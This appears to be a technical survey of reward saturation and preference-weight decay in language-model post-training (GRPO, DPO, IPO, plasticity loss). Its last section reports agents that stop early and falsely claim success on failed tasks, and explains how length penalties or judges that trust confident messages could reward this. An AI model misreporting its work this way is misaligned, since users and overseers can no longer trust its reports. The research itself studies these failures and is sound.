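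Liang and colleagues compared LEEPS with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus DAPO's filter. All runs used groups of eight and the same training problems. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Model and method | Average score | Answers generated | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 37.04 | 573,000 | 6.8 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, DAPO's filter | 38.03 | 1,260,000 | 10.4 |
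| 1.5 billion parameters, LEEPS | 39.16 | 573,000 | 6.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 45.19 | 369,000 | 12.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, DAPO's filter | 45.56 | 768,000 | 16.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, LEEPS | 47.53 | 369,000 | 12.1 |

The filter more than doubled the number of answers and raised the score by a point or less. It had the highest share of mixed groups, but fewer of them were of medium difficulty, meaning that 30% to 70% of the answers were correct. Liang and colleagues suggest this may explain part of its lower score, since a filter that removes only unanimous groups treats a group with one failure the same as an evenly split group.

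When agents take many steps, the trainer can also stop a group partway through. Zhai and Wang compared the eight attempts after 10 of 30 steps and stopped the group if the sequences of actions were almost identical. Among 100 sampled groups, this rule would have stopped 7 of the 14 all-success groups, 10 of the 25 all-failure groups and, by mistake, 4 mixed ones. Across four random seeds, it shortened full training runs by 10.7%. Success on 50 unseen tasks rose by 2.5 percentage points, which is little more than one task.

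All these methods choose among prompts and depend on a supply of unsaturated ones. If the model answers nearly every available problem correctly, a filter will keep sampling without filling the batch, and a predictor will have no useful prompts to select.

### Starting from a failed answer

A problem that the model solves 97% of the time still has a few wrong answers, and failure-prefix conditioning, from January 2026, uses them to make the problem harder. The procedure has four steps:

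1. The researchers sample 128 answers to each question and keep the questions with 121 to 127 right answers.
2. They take one wrong answer to each of these questions and cut it off at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length.
3. The model completes each of the nine fragments several times, and the researchers keep the fragment from which it reaches the right answer closest to half the time.
4. They train with GRPO on the question followed by that fragment, so the model has to notice the error and recover from it.

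Because the fragment is part of the prompt, GRPO rewards or penalises only what the model writes afterwards. The lower success rate restores the training signal. At a 97% success rate, all 16 answers would be correct in about 61% of groups, compared with almost none at 50%.

On the 2,147 saturated questions, where ordinary training had gained almost nothing, training on failure prefixes raised the average over five maths benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%, a slightly larger gain than from medium-difficulty problems. Choosing prefixes with a success rate near 25% gave 44.2%, and choosing those near 75% gave 43.9%. A version that used less compute, by skipping step 3 and cutting every wrong answer off at its midpoint, reached 44.3%.

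The model trained on failure prefixes became better at recovering from mistakes. For each of 131 test questions, the researchers gave each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 6.5 points for the failure-prefix model, 12.0 points for the original model and 16.9 points for the one trained on medium problems. But when given the first 30% of a right answer, the failure-prefix model gained only 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original, so it had apparently also become less likely to follow correct reasoning.

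Training on the same fragments also stopped improving the model after 600 steps. The researchers then collected fresh failures from the improved model and trained for another 600 steps, which raised the best average to 45.0%. That gain of half a point is small, and it is measured between the best checkpoints of the two runs.

The method also requires sampling 960,000 answers before training begins, 128 for each of 7,500 questions, and it still cannot use the 2,455 questions that produced no failures. The experiments covered one small model and only mathematics. Adding the unsaturated MATH questions to the failure prefixes unexpectedly lowered the average to 42.3%, and the researchers could only speculate about why.

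### Adding wrong answers on purpose

Yang and colleagues went further and had the model write wrong answers deliberately. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, only on 4,300 MATH problems for which all eight answers from the original model were correct. For each problem, they replaced two of the eight answers with wrong ones. They asked the model to write these as a student with one subtle and plausible misconception, without mentioning the misconception. With six right and two wrong answers, each right answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

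They compared this with many other ways of restoring differences within a group. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Plain GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Supervised training on a larger model's solutions | 27.51 | 35.62 |
| GRPO with irrelevant information in the problem | 28.05 | 39.26 |
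| GRPO with rephrased problems | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| GRPO with more random sampling | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| GRPO with an added reward-model score | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| GRPO with an added score for sound reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| GRPO with an added score for unusual solutions | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| GRPO with two deliberately wrong answers | 31.53 | 41.22 |

Deliberately wrong answers gave the best result for both models, 2.6 and 2.5 points above plain GRPO. The smaller model's gain persisted across three random seeds, with an average of 32.04 compared with 29.38 for plain GRPO. The gain was only 0.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family.

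The gain on the 4B model is less solid than the average suggests. Nearly half of it comes from GPQA, a science test, where plain GRPO lowered the score from 38.89 to 31.31 and GRPO with the wrong answers raised it to 40.40. The two methods tied at 70.60 on MATH-500, the benchmark closest to the training problems, and plain GRPO was ahead by almost two points on the 2025 AIME.

Training with plain GRPO on problems that supposedly had no signal left raised the 4B model's average by three points, probably because the set still included many problems that the model sometimes got wrong. A problem with a success rate of 0.9 has a 43% chance of producing eight correct answers in a row. The failure-prefix experiment screened its problems with 128 answers, and plain GRPO gained almost nothing there, although the model and benchmarks were also different.

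How the wrong answers were produced mattered as much as how many there were. In one test, Yang and colleagues made wrong answers by changing only the final result of right ones. The rewards varied as much as before, but the two models' average scores fell to 27.70 and 33.38, below both plain GRPO and the original models. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, so an altered result makes the model less likely to repeat the sound reasoning that came before it. When a misconception runs through the whole solution, the penalty falls on text that does lead to a wrong result.

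The method also worked when only part of the data was saturated. When saturated problems made up 40% of the training set, the average was 39.78, compared with 37.97 for plain GRPO. In a trial they call preliminary, the researchers checked for newly saturated problems every ten steps and found 443 more by step 80. They note that all the training used problems whose answers a program can check.

### Why artificial zeros hurt the larger model

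If the trouble is a lack of variation in the rewards, a trainer might simply invent some. Yang and colleagues tested this by padding each saturated group with k imaginary answers that had a reward of 0. The mean falls below 1, so all eight real answers then have the same positive advantage:

A = √( k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)) )

This version of the formula uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rewards. The advantage grows with each additional zero among the rewards, but the 4B model's average did not improve.

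| Zeros added | Advantage of each real answer | Average score of Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 38.74 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 36.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32.90 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 35.87 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 32.36 |

Every padded version did worse than plain GRPO, and with two or eight zeros the model performed worse than before training. Yang and colleagues explain that the padding makes the advantages larger without distinguishing one answer from another.

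Adding imaginary wrong answers with a reward of zero can do harm as well as fail to help. If the model is almost always right, they give every sampled answer the same positive advantage. By the rule about baselines, this is like adding a constant to every return, so the average update stays close to zero. But each batch contains only a few answers, so the pushes towards different answers don't cancel exactly. The model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to write, and adding more zeros makes this random movement larger. Unlike an imaginary wrong answer, a real one contains text that the update can make less likely.

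This account doesn't explain the results for the smaller model, where two zeros raised the average from 28.93 to 29.15 and three raised it to 30.70. A model that is usually right may benefit from greater confidence in its usual answers, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) use a milder form of the same idea. They estimate the success rate as (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of right answers out of n, which is the same as adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. For eight right answers out of eight, the estimate is 0.9 instead of 1, so each answer still scores 0.1 above the baseline. Zhang and colleagues report that their full method used about 48% less computation than GRPO and matched or improved on its scores. The method also changes how many answers it samples and which ones it keeps, so the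 result doesn't show that the imaginary answers helped.

### Ranking the correct answers

A finer reward can also break ties by scoring some correct answers higher than others. Liu and colleagues did this in the second stage of SCOPE-RL. A wrong answer earns 0, so the model can't gain by making wrong answers shorter or more elegant. For a right answer, a separate language model labels each step of the reasoning as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The reward is the share of useful steps, reduced by penalties for the other kinds and by a mild penalty for length.

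In SCOPE-RL, training when every sampled answer was correct mostly improved the style of the answers. On one set of training problems, the first stage, which gives partial credit on hard problems, raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 40.5% to 65.9%. The second stage added 0.5 points and shortened the answers by 16%. On another set, the second stage added 2.4 points and shortened the answers by 4%.

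GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes such rewards riskier than they look, because it can turn a tiny difference in score into a full-sized update. Suppose that seven correct answers score 0.80 and the eighth scores 0.81. The eighth then has an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same as if only the eighth had been correct. The difference in score may be just a quirk of the judging model. Verma warns that a reward with a range gives the model more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right. When every answer in a group is already correct, the model can raise its score only in those ways.

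## How preference pairs lose weight during training

In preference training, each example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has picked as better. As the network learns to rank a pair correctly, that pair influences the updates less and less. This decline is more gradual than in GRPO, where a group of answers provides a learning signal until every answer is right, and then the signal vanishes at once.

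A "preference weight" here is how much one example influences training. It is not a desire stored in the model, and the model does not use it after training ends.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

To train a reward model from comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two answers' scores, r(A) and r(B), into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

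The margin m of a pair is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. Training minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(m)

The slope of this loss determines how hard the pair pushes its two scores apart. Its size is the pair's weight:

weight = sigmoid(−m)

This is also the probability that the reward model still gives to the wrong choice.

| Margin | Probability given to the right choice | Weight of the pair |
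|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

At a margin of 5, a pair has about one seventy-fifth of the influence it had at a margin of 0, so it has almost no further effect on training. This slows only the fitting of the reward model, which still scores the better answer 5 points higher. A policy later trained on those scores receives the whole difference unless the trainer compresses the scores with a second sigmoid.

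Many pairs never reach a wide margin. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, found that the margins of ordinary reward models clustered around zero on HH, a public set of comparisons. GPT-4 rated how much better the preferred answers were, and its ratings were spread over four degrees, from negligible to distinct. The researchers then trained a reward model with the loss −log sigmoid(m − k), where k is larger for clearer preferences. With k = 2, a pair at a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.12. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH test set and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had rated, a small gain for the extra labelling. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids numerical ratings by asking which of two preferences is stronger, and uses the margin of the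 weaker one as a minimum for the margin of the stronger one.

### One pair under direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Like the KL penalty in GRPO, it compares the policy π with a frozen reference model, π_ref. If w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, the log-ratio gap is

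h = [log π(w) − log π_ref(w)] − [log π(l) − log π_ref(l)]

The margin is β·h, where β is a constant that developers often set near 0.1. Putting this margin into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the gradient

∇loss = −β · sigmoid(−β·h) · [∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)]

A step against this gradient makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The sigmoid is the same weight as before. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate when trained without this weight.

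Suppose the policy starts with a log probability of −50 for the preferred answer and −48 for the rejected one. The policy and the reference are still identical, so the gap is 0 and the weight is 0.5, even though the policy slightly favours the rejected answer. Later, the preferred answer's log probability has risen by 5 to −45 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 15 to −63, so the gap is 20. At β = 0.1, the margin is 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.12. If each answer has 100 tokens, the log probabilities changed by an average of only 0.1 per token.

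Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, worked out how the gap of a single isolated pair grows over time t if the updates are very small:

e^(β·h) + β·h = β²·t + constant

The values below follow from this equation with β = 0.1 and a gap that starts at 0. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Time | Gap h | Margin β·h | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
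| 270 | 10 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 840 | 20 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 15,200 | 50 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 2.2 million | 100 | 10 | 0.00005 |

### Why a fading weight is not an end point

The weight never reaches zero, and the loss falls a little further whenever the gap widens. Late in training, the weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. The updates become small, but their sum has no upper limit, so the gap keeps growing as the logarithm of t. The final gap, whether 50 or some other value, therefore depends on when the trainer stops.

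Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced the problem to cases where one answer is always preferred to the other. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a preference probability of 1 only if the difference in scores is infinite. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss therefore never produces the rejected answer, no matter how strongly β is set to keep the policy close to the reference model.

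Small samples often produce unanimous labels. If 80% of people would prefer one answer, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a dataset with one label per pair contains no disagreement. When labels disagree, the loss has a finite minimum, where the pushes in the two directions balance. With an 80–20 split, this happens at a margin of log 4, or 1.39, which is a gap of 13.9 at β = 0.1.

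The gap can also widen without the answers getting better, because it measures only a difference. As it widens, both answers in a pair can become less likely while the policy shifts towards text that appears in no pair.

### A target for the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as an alternative to DPO. The DPO loss in effect rewards the log odds that a response is preferred, which go to infinity as the probability approaches 1. IPO rewards the probability itself, which can't exceed 1, so the pull towards the reference model still matters.

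For a single pair, this leads to a squared loss. IPO gives the preferred answer a target of 1/τ over the rejected one, and gives the same pair in reverse order a target of 0, where τ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. Adding the two squared errors gives (h − 1/τ)² + h², which is smallest halfway between the targets. Apart from constants, the loss is therefore

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

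With τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5, measured on the gap h without a factor of β. The push on the gap is 2·(5 − h), which is +10 at the start, 0 at the target and −6 at a gap of 8. IPO therefore shrinks a gap that has passed the target, whereas DPO would still widen it.

IPO's target is relative to the reference model, so training can leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference gives the rejected answer a log probability more than 1/(2τ) higher than the preferred answer's, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the rejected answer higher. For example, if that gap is 8 and τ = 0.1, IPO reduces it by 5, to 3, which leaves the rejected answer about 20 times as likely as the preferred one.

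DPO has a milder form of the same fault. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), its loss can be low while the policy prefers the rejected answer. If the reference favours that answer by 30, a gap of 20 lowers the pair's weight to 0.12 while the policy still favours the rejected answer by 10. DPO will correct the order if training lasts long enough, but with a weight that has already fallen.

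### How large the gaps become

Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs of answers to MATH problems. After 2,000 steps, the DPO gap had reached 1,540, while the IPO gap was fluctuating around its target of 5. On six more models, DPO gaps ended between 204 and 629, and IPO gaps stayed near 5. On other data, IPO gaps were further from the target, at 8.5 on a set of school maths problems and 1.1 on a set of programming tasks.

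A gap of 1,540 is far larger than the equation for one pair predicts. At β = 0.1 the margin would be 154, and the pair's own weight would be practically zero long before the margin got that large. But pairs share the network's weights, so an update for one pair also moves others, and the Adam optimiser rescales small gradients. The researchers fitted a lower effective β to account for such effects. With that one adjustment, they could predict how deliberately reversing some labels would change the gap. The final DPO gap fell from 1,041 with clean labels to 114 with 5% reversed (about 130 predicted), 97 with 10% (about 97) and 64 with 20% (about 61).

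A pair can also regain weight, because all pairs update the same parameters. As the easy pairs lose weight, the hard pairs supply most of the update. If that update narrows an easy pair's margin from 5 to 0, its weight returns to 0.5.

Giving the loss a finite minimum did not reliably produce a better model. The table shows accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. SimPO is similar to DPO but uses the average log probability per token and no reference model. Label smoothing assumes every label has a small chance of being wrong, which gives the loss a finite minimum.

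| Method | Finite end point in theory | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | not applicable | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| DPO | no | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| DPO with label smoothing | yes | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| IPO | yes | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| SimPO | no | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| SimPO with label smoothing | yes | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

Smoothing helped SimPO, though the difference on the DeepSeek model was within the noise, and it hurt DPO on all three models. IPO did no better than supervised training on two of the models, but the researchers used default settings for the established methods, so IPO might have done better with a tuned τ. The size of the margin is evidently a poor guide to the quality of the model. In a separate test, changing the amount of smoothing cut SimPO's final margin from 1,605 to 341, while accuracy at picking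 the preferred answer stayed between 49% and 52%.

### Changing how fast the weight fades

In DPO's gradient, β appears both inside the sigmoid and in front of it. *ξ-DPO* (2026) shows that, for a SimPO-type loss, a higher β makes the updates from well-separated pairs fade faster and strengthens those from misranked pairs. The same happens in DPO, where raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the gradient weight of a pair with a gap of +20 from 0.012 to 0.00002 and raises the weight at −20 from 0.088 to 0.5.

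A very low β doesn't keep the pairs teaching for longer, because it also shrinks every update. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, assumes that a pair stops mattering once the slope of its loss falls below some threshold c. The gap at that point is

h = (1/β) · log(β/c − 1)

If β is 2c or less, the pair starts below the threshold and training barely changes the model. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6c and shrinks above that. In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, c was about 0.0006. With that value, the formula gives a gap of 424 at β = 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. The trained models followed this pattern. They stayed close to the reference at β = 0.001 and below, and moved further from it at 0.002 than at 0.01.

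Kruzhilov divides the loss by β, so that each pair's initial gradient weight is 0.5 for any β. Retuning the learning rate has much the same effect, and he claims no gain in quality. His results also show that the DPO loss curve is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Two runs with nearly identical validation losses differed about threefold in their KL divergence from the reference model and by 14 percentage points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark.

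β-DPO, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), adapts β to the data and uses a larger value for pairs with a large difference in reward, to avoid overfitting them. *RePO* (2025) replaces the gradual decline in weight with a cut-off, so that all pairs below a target margin have the same weight and those above it have none. A cut-off can drop pairs too early. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) found that a loss that drops easy pairs did consistently worse than DPO, which the paper explains by saying that small models need the easy pairs to learn the basics.

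*FocalPO* (2025) also reduces the weight of pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. DPO gives these pairs the most weight, though some of them may be mislabeled. FocalPO's weight peaks near a margin of zero and falls off on both sides.

### Choosing pairs by their margin

Trainers can also select pairs by margin before training, but "margin" can mean two things. An outside reward model's margin estimates how much better one answer is than the other, while the policy's own margin measures how far training has already separated them. A useful pair would have a large reward-model margin and a small policy margin.

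*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested the outside margin on image generators. A reward model scored four images per prompt, which gives six possible pairs, and the generators were trained with DPO on the largest-margin pair, the smallest-margin pair, or all six. Training on the largest-margin pairs led to the fastest learning and the best final result, and training on the smallest-margin pairs was slowest. A tiny difference in score may be noise, yet DPO treats it as a full preference. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives theoretical support for choosing large-margin pairs. It proves that DPO converges faster if the trainer more often samples pairs with large margins that agree with the policy's probabilities.

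*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead uses the margin β·h to measure difficulty. This requires a model that has already moved away from its reference. At the start of DPO, every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the weights don't yet differ between easy and hard pairs.

### Fresh pairs and other models' mistakes

Once most weights have become small, a trainer can have the current policy write new answers, collect new judgements and make the current policy the new reference. This resets every gap to 0 and every weight to 0.5. It also changes the training target, since *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the best policy under IPO depends on how the trainer samples the pairs.

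A preference pair can have full weight and still not produce a useful update. The DPO gradient multiplies the weight by the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and if the answers are nearly alike, those gradients largely cancel. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. A wrong answer that returns the smallest number contrasts clearly with the right one, while a wrong answer that fails only by returning zero when every number is negative shares most of its content with the right one.

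The experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming tasks. Each model first learned from GPT-4o's solutions, then trained with DPO on 24,248 other prompts. The preferred answer was always a correct GPT-4o solution, and only the source of the wrong answer varied. In all 18 combinations tested, wrong answers from a smaller model produced a better result than wrong answers from the model being trained. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when the wrong answers came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model instead of the original model of its own size.

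Wrong answers that the student was unlikely to write also worked better than likely ones from the same source (63.1% against 61.9% in one comparison). Even wrong answers with shuffled tokens, attached to unrelated prompts, did better than gibberish of the same length, so part of the benefit didn't depend on specific mistakes. All these pairs were fixed before DPO began, so the experiments don't test whether collecting new pairs during training would help.

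## What a trained agent does once it earns the maximum

An agent does not put in less effort when its learning signal vanishes. Its weights and what it observes determine how many steps it takes, how long its answers are and how often it checks them, and a zero update leaves the weights unchanged. A policy that succeeds on 99% of attempts therefore keeps succeeding at that rate.

*ExTra* (2026) contains a short proof that, for saturated groups in GRPO, the reward-driven part of the objective is zero for every setting of the weights. An update on such a group therefore does not favour a shorter or more careless answer.

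If the policy got worse for some other reason, the training signal would return. About 8% of groups of eight answers contain a failure when the success rate is 99%, and 57% do when it is 90%. Each of those groups pushes the success rate back up. This corrects only what the reward measures, so the style and variety of the answers can still change.

### What moves the weights when the reward does not

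Training usually includes more than the reward, and in a saturated group a KL penalty can still pull the policy towards the reference model. In the two-action example with a penalty of strength β, the slope of the reward is p(1 − p) and the slope of the penalty is β·p(1 − p)·(θ − θ_ref). They balance at

θ = θ_ref + 1/β

If the reference policy succeeds half the time, θ_ref is 0. A strong penalty of β = 0.2 then holds the trained policy at a success rate of 99.3%, and at β = 0.04 the shortfall from 100% is too small to measure. In a real network, prompts share weights, so the penalty can have side effects that this example leaves out.

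*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested what happens when a whole training set lacks a reward signal. The researchers sampled 512 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and selected 190 MATH problems that it had solved either every time or never. They then trained the model on these problems using GRPO, with groups of eight answers and a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.001. The advantage vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The paper concludes that such problems mainly limit how far the policy moves from the reference model and do not build new ability.

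Because the set mixed mastered problems with unsolved ones, the experiment doesn't show what happens to a policy that trains only on problems it has mastered. A model with a perfect record may also still fail occasionally. A model that fails on 0.6% of attempts has about a 5% chance of getting 512 right in a row.

In an ordinary GRPO run on MATH with eight answers per prompt, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found groups without a reward signal, with answers either all correct or all wrong, in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it.

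The effect of the KL penalty depends on where the trainer applies it. *ARES* (2025) compares a separate KL term, which stays outside the group comparison, with a penalty subtracted from each answer's reward. Subtracting the penalty from the reward adds variance to the advantages. Eight correct answers also no longer receive equal rewards, because some have moved further from the reference model than others, and GRPO magnifies those small differences.

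Some trainers drop the penalty. The LEEPS experiments set its weight, β, to zero, so a saturated group added nothing to the update. Training without the penalty can be unstable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty made more errors as training went on when the reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty in that paper measured the distance from the policy that had just generated the answers, so it limited the change in each round but did not pull the model back to its starting point.

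An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, can change a model much more. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model generated eight answers to each copy. Accuracy on that problem levelled off near 100% before step 100, but the average score on six maths benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

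Rare failures probably account for part of that gain. At 99% accuracy, the 1,024 answers in each step would include about ten wrong ones, so the learning signal had not vanished. The entropy bonus also mattered, since the model improved little after step 150 without it. Training with the bonus alone, without the reward, raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps. Training with only the KL penalty and weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, gave 39.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that for some training problems the improvement came mostly from better answer formatting.

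After about 1,300 training steps, when the model had already mastered the training problem, its answers to that problem became much longer. Later they mixed the correct working with unintelligible text in several languages. Its answers to test problems stayed readable. The reward depended only on the final result, so it did not penalise the gibberish.

Continued sampling can also narrow the range of solutions a model finds. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Problems the model answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training weight.

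| Measure | After epoch 5 | After epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| At least one success in 256 attempts | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Chen and colleagues explain that correct solutions the model already favours appear in more samples, so training reinforces them more often and other correct solutions become rarer. The model succeeds as often as before on its first try but has fewer alternatives when that try fails. The size of the effect may differ under GRPO, because Chen and colleagues scored right answers +1 and wrong ones −1, and in one of their tests, groups with no right answer still changed the model.

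### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data after long training. It can flatten a training curve, as reward saturation can, because the network responds poorly even to a strong signal. When the reward is saturated, the network has nothing to learn from, even if it could still learn.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. The tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

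The same researchers used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to train a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk forwards. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant adapted less and less well. When they kept the friction constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing in every episode.

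The ant failed because training kept changing its weights, though an observer might think it had lost interest in a reward it already knew how to earn. The reward function had not changed. Most of the network's units had become nearly inactive, and the weights had grown steadily. If the researchers had frozen the weights after 3 million steps, the policy would have stayed as it was. They largely prevented the collapse by penalising large weights and continually resetting a few little-used units.

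Later work found the problem in language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each full rotation, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. Larger models at first learned Vietnamese faster as training went on, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

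T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary. For a model with a billion parameters, the law predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation from much smaller models, and the measured effects were small. The three smallest models the researchers tested on a constant mixture of all eight languages also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. These models learned to predict text and received no reward, which shows that plasticity loss does not require reward saturation.

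Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links the decline partly to growing weights, which make each update smaller relative to the network, and reports that raising the learning rate again can help. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that neither weight size nor the share of inactive units consistently tracked it.

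Plasticity loss can also occur at a different time from reward saturation, which usually sets in late, when the agent already succeeds. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise and found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training.

The size of the gradient can also help distinguish saturation from other causes of stalled training. In a saturated group, the gradient from the reward is zero. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found large gradients in language models that had received too much supervised training before reinforcement learning, even though their weights moved little and their performance barely improved.

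*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) proposes a direct test in which the trainer strengthens the training signal and sees whether learning resumes. In the paper's model, the rate of learning is a product of the signal's strength and the number of places in the network where a new skill can form. A stronger signal helps if the signal was weak, but has no effect if no such places remain. If an agent has stopped improving, the trainer could strengthen the signal by switching to a harder task on which some attempts earn more than others. An agent whose old reward was saturated should start learning again, while one that has lost plasticity should learn slowly or not at all.

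### Language-model agents that stop too early

Some language-model agents that use tools to complete multi-step tasks stop before the work is done, which can look like satiation. Recent classifications of agent failures have several names for this behaviour. *SHIELDA* (2025) calls it "Stopping Too Early" and attributes it to signs of partial success and shallow checks of the outcome. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines "premature termination" as stopping before the required end conditions hold, and "termination miss" as continuing to act after giving the final answer. *DIG to Heal* (2026) applies a similar pair of definitions to groups of cooperating agents.

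Agents often stop voluntarily in failed runs, but that doesn't always mean they gave up. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of setting up software for deployment, includes "gave up early" among its 14 categories of failure. Of 313 unresolved episodes, 103 reached a limit on steps or time, and in most of the rest the agent submitted its work. Some of those submissions may have been complete attempts with mistakes. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents could end a run by marking the task complete. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often did so early, while 21 of the 60 runs across all models ended only because the agent used up its 5 million tokens.

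Many agents also report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the databases they were supposed to change. In simulated customer service, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps, agents falsely claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they reported a status. They often read information, changed nothing and reported the task complete.

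Training on short episodes could cause an agent to stop early. If its training episodes all ended after 30 steps, it has had no practice with longer tasks and may have learned to submit something by step 30. Training a second copy on longer episodes would test this.

A penalty for length can make early stopping the best policy. Suppose a final check takes ten steps, each step reduces the reward by 0.005, and the check raises the chance of success from 95% to 98%. The check adds 0.03 to the expected reward but brings a penalty of 0.05, so the learning signal is still present and trains the agent to skip the check.

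An agent may also misjudge whether it has finished. Advani's results fit this explanation, and the low telecom figure suggests that independent checks help, although the telecom tasks also differed in other ways. Flawed rewards could make the problem worse. The language models that Advani used to judge the runs tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. If a trainer used such a judge to assign rewards, agents could earn more by ending with a confident message.

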